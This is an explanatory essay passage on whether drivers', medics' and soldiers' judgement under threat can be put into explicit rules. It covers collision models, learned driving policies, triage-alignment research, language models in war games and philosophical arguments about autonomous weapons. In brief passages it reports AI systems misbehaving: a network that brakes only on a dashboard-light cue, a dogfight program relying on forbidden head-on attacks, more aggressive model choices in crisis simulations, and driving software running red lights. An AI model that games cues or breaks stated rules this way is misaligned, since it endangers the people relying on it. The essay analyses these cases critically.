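Suppose the driver is travelling at 60 kilometres per hour and the other car at 30, so the gap closes at 8.3 metres per second. The gap shrinks by 9.6 metres before the driver brakes and by another 7 metres before the speeds match. The driver therefore avoids a collision if the gap when the other car strays is more than about 16.5 metres, or two seconds at that closing speed. An automated system should avoid that collision too. If the gap is only 10 metres, the modelled driver crashes.

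A car's sensors can measure every condition in this model, so the model is an explicit rule. But it leaves out much of what makes an experienced driver good. Such a driver may see a car in the next lane catching up with a slow lorry, expect it to pull out, and ease off before it moves sideways. The modelled driver does nothing until the car strays. An alternative model in the same guidance partly makes up for this by grading the danger and braking gently at first.

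Waymo, the driverless taxi company, uses a model of a driver who is "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict" (NIEON). The modelled driver's response time depends on how quickly the situation departs from what the driver expected. If the car ahead brakes hard, evidence that something is wrong builds up almost at once and the driver responds quickly. The evidence takes longer to build up when the car slows gradually, so the response takes longer too. Waymo's researchers estimated this relationship from recordings of real crashes and near-crashes.

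In 2022 Waymo published simulations based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. It replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake with either the modelled driver or its own system. The modelled driver prevented 62.5 per cent of the crashes, and Waymo's system prevented 75 per cent. The formula gives the modelled driver no special skill but assumes constant attention. No real person is constantly attentive, so this is a stricter standard than an average driver.

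### A distance that is always safe

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, does not imitate a driver's reactions. Researchers at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its best-known rule sets a following distance large enough that the car behind can stop in time even if the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the formula:

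d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + ρa)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here vᵣ is the speed of the car behind, v_f is the speed of the car in front, and ρ is the response time of the car behind. The formula describes the worst case. During the response time, the car behind speeds up at its maximum acceleration, a. It then brakes at only b, the least braking it is guaranteed to apply, while the car in front brakes at its maximum, B. The first three terms add up to the distance the car behind needs to stop, and the last is the distance the car in front needs.

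Comparing where the two cars stop is enough, because the gap between them is smallest either at the beginning or at the end. If they ever reach the same speed, the car in front is slower from then on, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour). The response time is half a second, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 4 and B is 8. The car behind covers 12.5 metres during its response time, plus 0.25 metres because it is speeding up, and then 84.5 metres while braking. The car in front stops in 39.1 metres. The safe distance is 12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 39.1, or about 58 metres.

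The result depends on the assumed braking. If the car behind is assumed to brake at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the required distance falls to 30 metres, and at 8 it falls to 16. Somebody has to choose these numbers, and a choice that is safe on a dry road may not be safe in the rain. The formula also assumes that the car in front brakes to a stop. If it hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, the car behind would need about 97 metres.

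A car at a safe distance may accelerate or brake freely within its limits. Once the distance is too short, it must carry out a prescribed "proper response", as *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains. In the example, that means braking at 4 metres per second squared or more after the half-second is over. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that such responses can be quite harsh, reducing comfort and using more fuel. In dense traffic, other drivers would move into a gap of 58 metres, and the car would have to slow down each time to open a new one.

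The rule's great advantage is that the car does not have to guess what the driver in front intends. A human driver guesses constantly, from cues such as a drifting wheel or a turned head, but could list few of them. Under RSS, the car prepares for the worst that the other driver could reasonably do. RSS aims only to ensure that the car never causes an accident, and other people can still drive into it. If two cars collide, the blame falls on whichever failed to make the proper response.

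### Checking the models against real drivers

RSS can be a good rule even if no driver follows it. The UN and Waymo models need more evidence from human behaviour, because they are supposed to represent what a person could have done. If the modelled driver reacts more slowly than real people, an automated car can pass the test and still be worse than the drivers it replaces.

*Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025) describes a more realistic model that covers the driver's whole response, including whether they brake or steer. Like the model of the shooting task, it uses evidence accumulation. It simulates what drivers do when the car ahead brakes or an oncoming car crosses into their lane. Its results closely matched drivers' timing and choice of manoeuvre in a driving-simulator experiment.

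Near-crashes on real roads are a harder test than a simulator because the drivers are not expecting an experiment, may be looking elsewhere and can get hurt. Researchers can replace the person in a recorded near-crash with the modelled driver and see whether it also avoids a crash. If it often crashes where ordinary people did not, the standard is too lenient. If it rarely crashes, the result is less informative, because the driver in a near-crash by definition escaped, perhaps by luck. A fair comparison therefore also needs recordings of actual crashes.

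## Does learning from examples remove the need for rules?

The formulas for a careful driver start from measurements such as the gap to the car ahead, so another part of the system must first find that car in a camera image. People do this without effort but cannot say how. David Autor, the economist who named Polanyi's paradox, argued in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) that such tasks explain much of what computers have and have not changed about work. Programmers automate a task by writing down its steps, so computers took over bookkeeping and much repetitive factory work but made far less progress with jobs that need judgement and common sense.

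Autor saw two ways round the paradox. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until the task needs little judgement, as aviation authorities did when they required transponders, or they can have a machine infer the rule from examples. He thought the second approach might disappoint. A machine shown thousands of pictures of chairs might still fail to recognise an unusual one, because what makes it a chair is that people can sit on it. Machines have since become far better at recognising objects, mostly by learning from examples.

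### Copying recorded choices

The simplest way to obtain a learned policy is imitation, in which engineers record what people saw and did. ALVINN, a program that Dean Pomerleau developed at Carnegie Mellon University from the late 1980s, learned to steer a van this way. A small neural network took in a 960-pixel camera image and produced a steering direction. Its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each pixel affected the result, were random at first, so the steering was too. Whenever the network's direction differed from the human driver's, the training procedure adjusted every weight slightly to reduce the difference. After a few minutes of human driving, the network could follow the same road by itself, although nobody had programmed in what the edge of a road looks like.

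Bootstrapping also copies a person's judgements, but a researcher has to list the cues first. ALVINN needed only the pixels.

Pomerleau noticed early on that recordings of good driving contain almost no examples of getting back into a lane, because good drivers stay in theirs. A small error takes a machine trained on them to a position that the recordings do not cover, where its steering is less reliable and the next error is likely to be larger.

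Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this drift in 2010. Suppose a machine makes ten decisions a second and gets one in a thousand wrong in familiar situations. If it recovered from each mistake at once, it would make an average of 0.1 wrong decisions in ten seconds. In the worst case it never recovers from the first mistake, and every later decision is wrong too. The total is then roughly

wrong decisions = ε × T² / 2

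where ε is the error rate and T is the number of decisions. That is about 5 in ten seconds and almost 20 in twenty, so doubling the time nearly quadruples the errors.

Pomerleau solved this by shifting and rotating the recorded images, as if the van had strayed, and pairing each with the steering that would bring it back. Ross and Bagnell later proposed letting the machine drive, asking an expert what they would have done in the positions it reached, and adding the answers to the examples. This works well for steering. But for judgements under threat, the expert would be sitting at a desk, answering about a danger somebody else is in, so the machine would copy considered opinions rather than instinct.

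Drift would matter less on Sullivan's hilltop, where the machine has one main decision to make. The greater risk there is that the recordings never show anyone doing push-ups.

A network trained by imitation can also pick up the wrong cue. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine (2019) give the example of a network that learns from a camera inside the car, which shows a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network can match the recordings almost perfectly by braking whenever the light is on. When it drives by itself, the light never comes on, so it never brakes.

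### Trial and error in a simulator

A machine can also learn without copying anyone. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives points for the results. Training then makes the machine more likely to repeat the choices that led to high scores.

In a DARPA contest in August 2020, a program that Heron Systems had trained in this way beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. It relied on head-on gun attacks, which pilots' training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. Like TacAir-Soar, it did not have to find its opponent, because the simulator supplied the opponent's position.

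Elia Kaufmann and colleagues set a harder test in 2023 with Swift, a small racing drone that used its own camera. After training mostly in simulation, it won 15 of 25 real races against three human champions. The human pilots could carry on after a crash if their drones still worked, but Swift's training had not covered that.

This method still needs people to write some rules. They have to decide how many points to deduct for a crash, as the designers of ACAS X had to decide how much worse a collision was than an alert. They also have to build the simulator, and the machine can learn to recognise only what the simulator includes. If the simulated soldiers never exercise, for example, the machine will not learn what push-ups mean, however many nights it trains on.

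### Does this refute the argument or concede it?

If training counts as programming, learned policies show that people can program a skill they cannot put into words. Drivers could not explain how they saw the road, but Pomerleau still trained a machine to follow it.

Learning from examples is consistent with Polanyi's view that apprentices learn from a master's example partly because the master cannot put the skill into words. Engineers turned to examples after many attempts to write the rules had failed, as he would have predicted.

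Both sides are right about different claims. The success of learned policies supports the claim that people cannot state their rules, and is strong evidence against the claim that no machine can match their judgement. It is much weaker evidence about whether a usable set of explicit rules exists, because a trained network might have learned a short rule that nobody had noticed, or a pattern too complicated for anyone to write down.

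### In what sense are the weights rules?

A trained network is a long calculation. Each unit in ALVINN's first layer multiplied the 960 brightness values by 960 weights, added up the results and passed on a signal that depended on the total. A person could carry out the same steps by hand and get the same steering direction. In that sense the weights are rules that the machine follows exactly.

The learned weights are not explicit rules, because the action depends on all of them together and no single weight corresponds to a condition that anyone could check. A condition such as "the weighted sum is above 0.4" also doesn't describe anything an inspector could look for on the road.

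Engineers have produced one policy both as explicit rules and as a trained network. ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for large drones, used a table in which each row is a rule, but the table took up too much memory. *Policy Compression* describes a network trained to reproduce the table's scores in about a thousandth of the space. The network gives nearly the same advice without storing any rows.

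### Getting readable rules back out

If a network has learned a short rule, researchers should be able to recover it. A common method is to give the network many cases, record its answers, and fit a decision tree (a branching series of questions) to those answers.

In 2017, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton trained a decision tree to copy a neural network that recognised handwritten digits. The tree got 96.8 per cent of new digits right, compared with at most 94.5 per cent for a tree trained without the network's help. But the network got 99.2 per cent right, so the copy made about four times as many errors. The copy was also hard to read, because each decision in it depended on the whole image.

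In 2018, Osbert Bastani and colleagues extracted a decision tree from a neural network that played the video game Pong, without losing accuracy. The tree had hundreds of branching points and got a perfect score. But its branches depended on the ball's position and movement, which the researchers had worked out from the screen beforehand.

A more recent example comes from *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), which looks for a simple rule in how a language model handles emergency triage. A language model is a program that learns to produce text from enormous numbers of examples. For 1,248 variants of the cases, the researchers asked the model how likely the patient was to need emergency care and, separately, what it recommended. They then calculated the single cost ratio that best explained the recommendations, meaning how many times worse the model treated a missed emergency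 than an unnecessary referral. If the ratio is R, a consistent decision-maker refers the patient whenever

probability of an emergency > 1 / (1 + R)

With a ratio of 9, the rule is to refer everyone whose chance of needing emergency care is above 10 per cent. Doctors could read this rule, argue about it and ask for a different ratio. But the rule is short only because the model has already estimated each patient's chance, and the ratio doesn't show how. Similarly, the model of the shooting task had a clear threshold but no account of how a picture becomes evidence.

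### Matching a trusted medic

Many decisions under pressure have no agreed right answer for a machine to learn. When DARPA (2022) announced its In the Moment research programme, it pointed out that two experienced military leaders might make different decisions in the same situation. According to *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024), the programme aims to develop algorithms for battlefield triage that share the key decision-making attributes of trusted people.

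Researchers first have to measure those attributes. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) did this in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* with short scenarios that each force a hard choice. One attribute is how much a medic values saving the most lives. A medic who scores highly might treat several moderately injured patients before one who is severely wounded. Cohn and colleagues record each attribute as a probability distribution, because its strength varies from case to case in the same person, and then measure how far a program's distribution differs from the medic's. Their early analyses suggested that an accurate profile would take 30 to 50 choices per scenario. They used fewer and smoothed the results, which makes the curve neater but doesn't replace the missing data.

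Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, tested language models on 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, such as fairness and risk aversion. They described an attribute in the model's instructions and asked it to choose as someone high or low in that attribute would. They also sampled ten answers, five for each level, and combined them in a weighted vote. The best model's accuracy rose from 49 to 83 per cent for high levels and from 51 to 86 per cent for low ones. Another model, Falcon, fell from 61 to 47 per cent for high levels and rose from 39 to 49 per cent for low ones. The scientists who wrote the scenarios also decided which answer showed which attribute, and meant this to be obvious, so the scores show that a model could apply a definition but not that it could match a real medic.

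*Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by the contractor Kitware, describes a later version that ends with an explicit rule. The language model rates how strongly each option reflects an attribute, and a simple calculation picks the option closest to the medic's profile. In an invented example, a medic scores 0.2 for "merit focus", the tendency to put patients who were not to blame first. The model rates "treat the victim before the attacker" at 0.9 and "treat whoever is bleeding most" at 0.3. The distances from the medic's score are 0.7 and 0.1, so the program picks the second option. Anyone can check the subtraction, but not why the model rated the first option 0.9. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), the paper behind this method, tested it on two general datasets, not on triage.

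*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports a study of 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The researchers measured each person's attributes, then showed them decisions by programs that were close to their profile, far from it or left at their usual settings. People trusted a program more if its decisions resembled their own, but the correlation was only 0.22 or 0.23, so resemblance accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. When they had to delegate to either the program matched to their profile or one at its usual settings, they chose the matched one 85 per cent of the time. These results are compatible because even a slight preference can decide a forced choice. The measured attributes also predicted how people behaved in a less scripted virtual-reality exercise, including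 the order in which they treated casualties.

British medics took part in a similar trial in October 2025. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, they reviewed the decisions of a "medic" and said whether they would delegate to it before learning it was an AI. Withholding this was a useful precaution, since people may trust or distrust a program simply because it is a program. The announcement, from March 2026, gives no results.

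In the Moment is more about values than instinct. Many of its scenarios describe the casualties in words, so the program does not have to detect that someone is bleeding. The trials also measure whether medics trust a program that resembles them, which is different from whether it deserves their trust. For example, the best match for a medic who favours casualties from his own unit would be a program that favours them too.

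### Language models in simulated crises

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China, set in 2026. Both groups recommended responses over two rounds, and the designers made sure that no option was clearly best. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on particular actions, and some were more aggressive. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' responses, although such players would considerably change a human team's discussion.

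*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) tested five models, which gave advice in their own words instead of choosing from a list. All five were inconsistent, and repeated runs could produce plans with little in common.

Current models are far more capable, so some of these failings may have disappeared. The games also tested deliberation about written briefings, not quick reactions to something in view.

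### Cars that learn from video

A car in danger may have less than a second to react, and it gets no written description of the situation. Several companies now train networks "end to end", from camera images to driving decisions, with no hand-written code in between. When Tesla moved its driver-assistance software to this design in early 2024, it said that a network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of explicit code.

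The software can handle many streets that nobody described to it, but learning skills that nobody can put into words has not stopped it from breaking simple rules. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas, after 58 reports of traffic violations while the software was in use. Some cars had driven through red lights or into oncoming lanes. Turing gave "Stop if you see red lights" as an example of a rule that anyone can state. A programmer could write it in one line for a car that can detect the light, but an end-to-end network has no such line to check. The reports do not show that the software is worse than a human driver, since they give no rate and people run red lights too.

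A close match with recorded driving is not good evidence that such a system is safe. Zhiqi Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that, on a widely used set of recordings, a program that used only the car's speed and recent movement, with no camera images, could predict the driver's path over the next few seconds about as well as leading systems. Most of the recordings showed cars going straight ahead, so easy cases hid the hard ones, as they had in the Osnabrück experiment.

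Some developers keep conventional rules as well. The system that Nvidia announced for the Mercedes-Benz CLA in January 2026 pairs an end-to-end network with a separate, conventional safety program.

### Right once and right every time

A machine that recognises danger has to do so reliably, and an average score can hide how often it fails. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, their average fell to 86 per cent.

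If its errors were independent, a model with 97 per cent accuracy would give sixteen correct answers in a row only 61 per cent of the time (0.97^16). The best models did better than that because their errors were concentrated in certain questions. That helps testers, who can find a mistake more easily if it happens every time. But across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right only some of the time.

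Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting. Most miscounts were close, typically off by one. This would matter at a checkpoint, where the first question in Keller and Katsikopoulos's tree is whether a car contains one person or more. Partly hidden objects also caused errors. Extra reasoning greatly improved the models' arithmetic but barely helped their visual perception. For one Google model, it raised the consistent score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions and by 3 on visual ones.

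Another type of error is closer to Sullivan's problem. In 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle, missing the detail that had changed. People in the control room made a similar mistake when they saw four men on a hilltop at night and concluded that the men were insurgents.

But the benchmark doesn't measure how well machines recognise danger. None of the questions involves a threat, and the pictures are still, so a model cannot use speed of approach. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, which makes failures more common than in everyday use. They tested general-purpose language models, not systems trained for driving or surveillance. People were right 90.8 per cent of the time on one try, but nobody tested whether they could be right sixteen times in a row. The results are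 a good reason to test a machine repeatedly on slightly different versions of the same danger, but they cannot show whether it would do better or worse than a soldier.

### What an inspector can check

Learned policies can deal with many cases that no author would have thought to list, but people lose the chance to find mistakes by reading. A careful reader of the three rules for the kitchen hob could have seen that the fan might draw flames into the duct before anyone lit the stove. Engineers mostly have to test a network by running it, and their tests may have the same gaps as its training. For example, the car that brakes when the dashboard light comes on would pass every test that used recordings of human drivers.

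Engineers can sometimes prove that a network has a certain property instead of only testing for it. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues examined the networks that had replaced the ACAS Xu table. They specified properties that the networks' advice should have, such as giving no warning when the other aircraft is far enough away. Their program proved that a network complied with some properties in every situation they covered, and it found situations in which a network violated others.

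This was feasible because the networks were small and had only five inputs, such as distance and speed. A camera image has millions. The main obstacle, which better computers would not remove, is that proving a car always brakes for a child requires someone to first define which images show a child. Networks are trained on examples because nobody could write that rule.

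## Can the moral part of the judgement be put into rules?

Even if someone defined which images show a child and which show an insurgent, a machine using these definitions would still have to decide whether harming the people it recognised was justified. On Sullivan's hilltop, knowing who the men were settled what to do, because nobody thinks friendly fire is justified. If they had been Taliban, other questions would have mattered, such as whether goatherds were nearby and whether the raiding party could take another route.

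Sometimes there is no doubt about who the target is. In his memoir of the First World War, the poet Robert Graves describes looking through a telescopic sight and seeing a German soldier taking a bath. The laws of war allowed Graves to shoot him, but Graves disliked the idea of killing a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who fired. More information about who the man was would not have helped Graves decide.

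### A code for kindness

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), the philosopher John McDowell gave the best-known argument that nobody can write this kind of judgement down. His example is kindness. A kind person reliably does what kindness requires because she sees that the situation requires it. McDowell contrasts her with a lioness defending her cubs, whom people call courageous only as a courtesy, because she acts on blind instinct. His argument is therefore not about defensive reactions. The kind person's sensitivity is closer to expert intuition, since she acquires it through upbringing and it works rather like perception.

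A programmer might begin with the rule "do not hurt people's feelings". But sometimes one person has a right to something that will upset another, and the right matters more. A kind person has to recognise such cases, so she also needs a sense of fairness and, by the same reasoning, every other virtue. McDowell concludes that however subtle a code is, there will be cases where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". This can happen even if the person who wrote the code has not changed her mind, because her view never fitted a formula.

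McDowell also describes someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Ranking friends above parties would give the right answer that evening, but he denies that anyone could settle all such rankings in advance. On each occasion, the virtuous person sees one fact as the important one. This is the problem of relevance again, applied to morality instead of landing an aircraft.

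McDowell offers little direct evidence that no moral code could work. He thinks any unprejudiced reader should find it implausible that an adult's moral outlook could be codified, and he spends most of his effort on the prejudice that people can be consistent only by following a formula. He borrows Wittgenstein's example of a pupil told to keep adding two. Even with a formula, people agree on how to continue only because they share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing. So the lack of a formula in ethics does not make moral judgements arbitrary.

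McDowell's argument is a good defence of moral judgement, but it does not rule out a code. By his account, arithmetic also depends on a shared sense of sameness, yet calculators can add two. His claim is also about a person's whole view of how to live, and the designer of a checkpoint system needs only a small part of that. A person who judges without a code will sometimes think later that she was wrong, so a code that occasionally seems wrong may still be better than her judgement.

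### Features that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of moral particularism, opposes principles more strongly than McDowell does. His main argument is that reasons depend on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. That it is funny may be a reason to make it in one case, a reason not to in another, and no reason either way in a third. McNaughton and Rawling use the example of cold weather, which is usually a reason to wear a coat but may be a reason not to if you want to impress your hosts in Moscow in midwinter.

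The same can happen at a checkpoint. If a warning shot will frighten the driver, that is a reason to fire it when fear will make him stop, but a reason not to when fear will make him accelerate.

Dancy's opponents, called generalists, accept such examples but reply that the changes may themselves follow rules. A production rule can include conditions about context, such as "fire a warning shot only if the driver can see where to stop". Kant arguably held a principle like this, in which a person's happiness counts in favour of an act when the act is compatible with the moral law and otherwise does not count. Dancy answers that if reasons depend on context, any principle that happened to fit them all would be a "cosmic accident". This objection matters to philosophers who want principles to explain why acts are right, but a programmer could use an accidental rule if it was reliable.

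Some features may count the same way in every case. McNaughton and Rawling have suggested that inflicting undeserved harm always counts against an act, and Garrett Cullity's *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons* also defends a weaker particularism, on which some considerations vary and others do not. This is of limited use to a programmer, because "undeserved" is a moral term and no sensor can detect whether harm is undeserved. A machine can detect speed, distance and perhaps fear, but these are the kinds of feature that can count for an act in one case and against it in another.

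The philosopher Richard Holton has proposed that moral principles contain a hidden clause. On his account, "lying is wrong" means that an act is wrong if it is a lie "and that's it", meaning that no other principle overrides this one in the circumstances. This may well be how people understand such principles. But a program would have to check that nothing else in the situation mattered, and its programmer would need to know everything that might matter.

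### If people can learn it, is there a pattern?

Children learn words such as "cruel" and "fair" from a modest number of examples, then apply them to new cases. Some philosophers argue that children could not do this unless the cases had something in common.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith made the argument in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They describe someone who learns that an act involves breaking a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and judges it right. When she learns that many more people died as a result, she returns to her first verdict. Each new fact is a plain description of what happened, and her verdict depends on these facts. If it didn't depend on them in a patterned way, her training could not have prepared her for a new case.

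Particularists can reply that the pattern exists but is visible only to people with human concerns. A blow, a joke and a silence can all be cruel, although they might have no physical features in common. Philosophers call this idea "shapelessness", and *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) defends a limited version of it against Jackson and his colleagues. McDowell would add that a hidden formula does not make learning any easier to understand, because guessing a universal formula from a few examples is at least as remarkable as learning to judge new cases correctly from them. He thinks that teaching changes which similarities a pupil notices, and that it works because pupil and teacher share a human nature and a way of life.

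Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, both generalists, argue that reliable moral skill requires a finite number of reasons and a finite number of circumstances that can strengthen, cancel or reverse them. Their critics reply that even wise people may fail in completely new situations, so these reasons and circumstances need not cover every case.

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If one missile strike is right and another wrong, something else about them must be different. In principle, someone could therefore make a table of every possible set of facts, with the correct verdict beside each. Both sides deny that this table would count as a moral principle, because most of the facts would be irrelevant and it would explain nothing. It would also be useless to a programmer, for the same reason as a table with 40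 cues.

Whatever people learn must be far more compact than that table. But the pattern may be compact only for someone who can already see it, as with a baby's "sick eyes". So the argument from learning gives good reason to think that a machine could learn some moral distinctions from examples, but it doesn't show that anyone could write them down.

### An argument against autonomous weapons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, turned McDowell's claim into an objection to weapons that choose their own targets. The philosopher John Danaher sets out the argument on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, roughly as follows:

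1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

Purves and colleagues also assume that anyone who fights in a war must be able to exercise moral judgement, which would rule out autonomous weapons. They wanted an objection that better sensors could never overcome, and they hold that their objection, if correct, applies to every future machine.

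They cite McDowell and Dancy to support the claim that moral judgement cannot be codified, but also cite philosophers who believe in moral rules. Brad Hooker, for example, thinks people should follow the rules that would have the best consequences, but accepts that deciding whether a rule applies can take sensitivity and imagination. Their case that a machine would need a code is much shorter and relies partly on Hubert Dreyfus's view that a list of instructions cannot replace tacit knowledge.

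Danaher finds the claim about codes uncertain. He also points out two ways in which a machine might acquire moral judgement without a code. It could infer its own principles from a large set of sample cases, or engineers could copy a human brain in silicon. Copying a brain is still speculative, but machines that learn from examples already exist.

The argument also depends on what "codifiable" means. If it means that someone can write explicit rules, the first premise is doubtful, because learned policies do many things for which nobody has written the rules. If it also covers whatever a machine can learn from examples, the first premise is safer, but McDowell's argument no longer supports the second, because he denied only that pupils learn a formula, not that they learn from examples. Purves and colleagues would need a separate reason to think that machines cannot learn as pupils do. McDowell's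 remark about a shared human life could be the start of one, since a machine has not grown up among people, and even a language model has only been trained on a great deal of their writing.

### Twenty mistakes or five

Even if no machine can exercise moral judgement, a machine might still kill fewer people wrongly. Purves and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake:

- An empirical mistake is getting the facts wrong, such as taking a camera for a gun.
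- A moral mistake is having the facts right but judging wrongly what they justify.
- A practical mistake is carrying out a sound decision badly, for example by firing too late.

They accept that machines may make fewer empirical and practical mistakes. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who is slow and often misreads the scene, so that 20 per cent of the targets he selects are morally inappropriate. For a machine without moral judgement, the figure is 5 per cent. In a hundred attacks, the soldier would wrongly target 15 more people than the machine, and it is hard to see how his better moral understanding could justify that.

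The comparison does not show which people are in the 5 per cent. Suppose one person in twenty is trying to surrender, and the machine fires at all of those people but makes no other mistakes. Its error rate is 5 per cent, yet nobody could surrender to it. The soldier's mistakes might be spread more evenly, and training or a better view might prevent some of them. An army would want to know the error rate for each kind of case as well as the total.

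Someone also has to decide which targets were inappropriate before anyone can calculate either figure. That takes moral judgement, but the people making it are not under threat. A panel could spend a week reviewing a decision that took a second, and its members could agree on most verdicts without agreeing on a set of moral rules.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues give another argument that would apply even to a machine that always chose correctly. They imagine a sociopath who fights in a just war and kills only people he may legitimately kill, but who never sees harm to others as a reason not to act. They also imagine a racist who enlists so that he can kill members of a group he hates, and who also breaks no rules. Many people would object to sending either man to war, although neither does anything that a good soldier would not do.

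They think an autonomous weapon is like the sociopath, because acting for a reason requires an attitude such as a belief or a desire, and machines have none. They admit that some sociopaths will always get into an army, but think it is much worse for a state to deploy large numbers of them as a matter of policy.

This objection concerns encoding in the strictest sense, in which a machine acts for the same reasons as a person. A natural reply is that the reasons can belong to someone else. The thermostat in the care home had no concern for the residents, but the people who required it did. A commander might likewise send out a weapon to protect civilians, but would not choose the individual people it killed.

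Purves and colleagues think there is always a strong reason not to use such weapons, but that other reasons can outweigh it, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They discuss a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians. Their objection applies to this mine because it would choose whom to kill without having the right reasons, but not to an ordinary mine, which doesn't choose at all. They accept that the more discriminating mine would still be better at sparing civilians. Anyone who had to walk across the field would surely prefer it, which suggests that the objection does not carry much weight.

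*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers do not always act for good reasons either. It argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. This answers the case of the racist, who has a bad motive, better than that of the sociopath, who merely lacks a good one. Simpson's *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (*Res Publica*, 2024) also rejects the original argument as unsound.

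Purves and Jenkins, two of the three original authors, later returned to the subject with Skerker in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They admit that critics of autonomous weapons have struggled to explain why it should matter morally whether a person or a machine does the killing. Their own objection is that machines cannot understand the value of a human life.

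### The soldier in the bath

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) applies McDowell's idea to commanders who use "opaque" systems, such as large neural networks, whose users cannot see how an input leads to an output. Wood and Rebera argue that good commanders have a sensitivity to what matters that cannot be written as rules, and can notice something important even when they are not looking for it, as Sullivan noticed the push-ups. A targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss a fact that bears on whether to attack him, such as that he is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. In their view, nobody could train a system on every such fact.

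A programmer could easily write "do not fire at a man who is bathing" for a machine that can recognise a bath, but that rule would not cover the next case. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell did not shoot at an enemy soldier who was running half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. The bathing rule would not have protected him, just as a rule about push-ups would not have protected the soldiers with the football.

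People also disagree about the verdict. Graves and his sergeant looked at the same man, and only Graves refused to fire. The sergeant might have said that the German would be shooting at them again the next day, and philosophers still argue about whether such killings are wrong. Wood and Rebera argue only that the machine would not notice the question, and they don't take a side on the answer. But a programmer who wanted to copy human judgement would have to choose between Graves's and the sergeant's.

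Wood and Rebera support their claim that these abilities are uncodifiable by arguing that, if people could codify them, the abilities "could – and likely would – be coded" into the machines already. The strength of this argument depends on how likely engineers would be to have coded a codifiable ability by now. Suppose someone starts out thinking that an ability is equally likely to be codifiable or uncodifiable. If the probability that engineers would have coded a codifiable ability by now is 95 per cent, the fact that they have not lowers the chance that it is codifiable from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent. If that probability is only 30 per cent, the chance falls only to about 41 per cent.

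The lower figure is preferable because a rule that nobody has written may still be possible to write. Neonatal nurses' cues for sepsis went unwritten until researchers interviewed them in the right way, and before then someone could have argued that the cues couldn't be codified. The rule behind Auto GCAS existed for decades before anyone put it into service. Armies have little incentive to pay for a rule that spares lawful targets, so the lack of one for bathing soldiers may show only that nobody asked for it. A missing rule is stronger evidence that none can be written where people have tried hard and failed, as Lenat's staff did with common sense.

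Even if the ability cannot be written as rules, a machine might still learn it. Wood and Rebera contend that AI systems cannot have such insights, but they infer this from what people can code, and they themselves note that large neural networks get much of their behaviour from data.

They are also optimistic about people, who they say are extremely good at noticing what matters or can be trained to be. Yet some soldiers at checkpoints in Iraq mistook a potato for a grenade and a U-turn for a threat. These mistakes do not refute the claim, since the soldiers may have lacked the right training, but they do show that an army cannot assume its people have this sensitivity.

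Wood and Rebera's advice does not depend on whether machines can ever match a commander's judgement. They treat this judgement as a limited supply that runs down with fatigue and overload. They advise a commander to avoid opaque systems by default and use one only if her judgement would otherwise run out before she had made all the critical decisions. For example, if an enemy opened a second front, she might let a system intercept incoming missiles and drones, which raises few moral questions, and keep the other decisions for herself.

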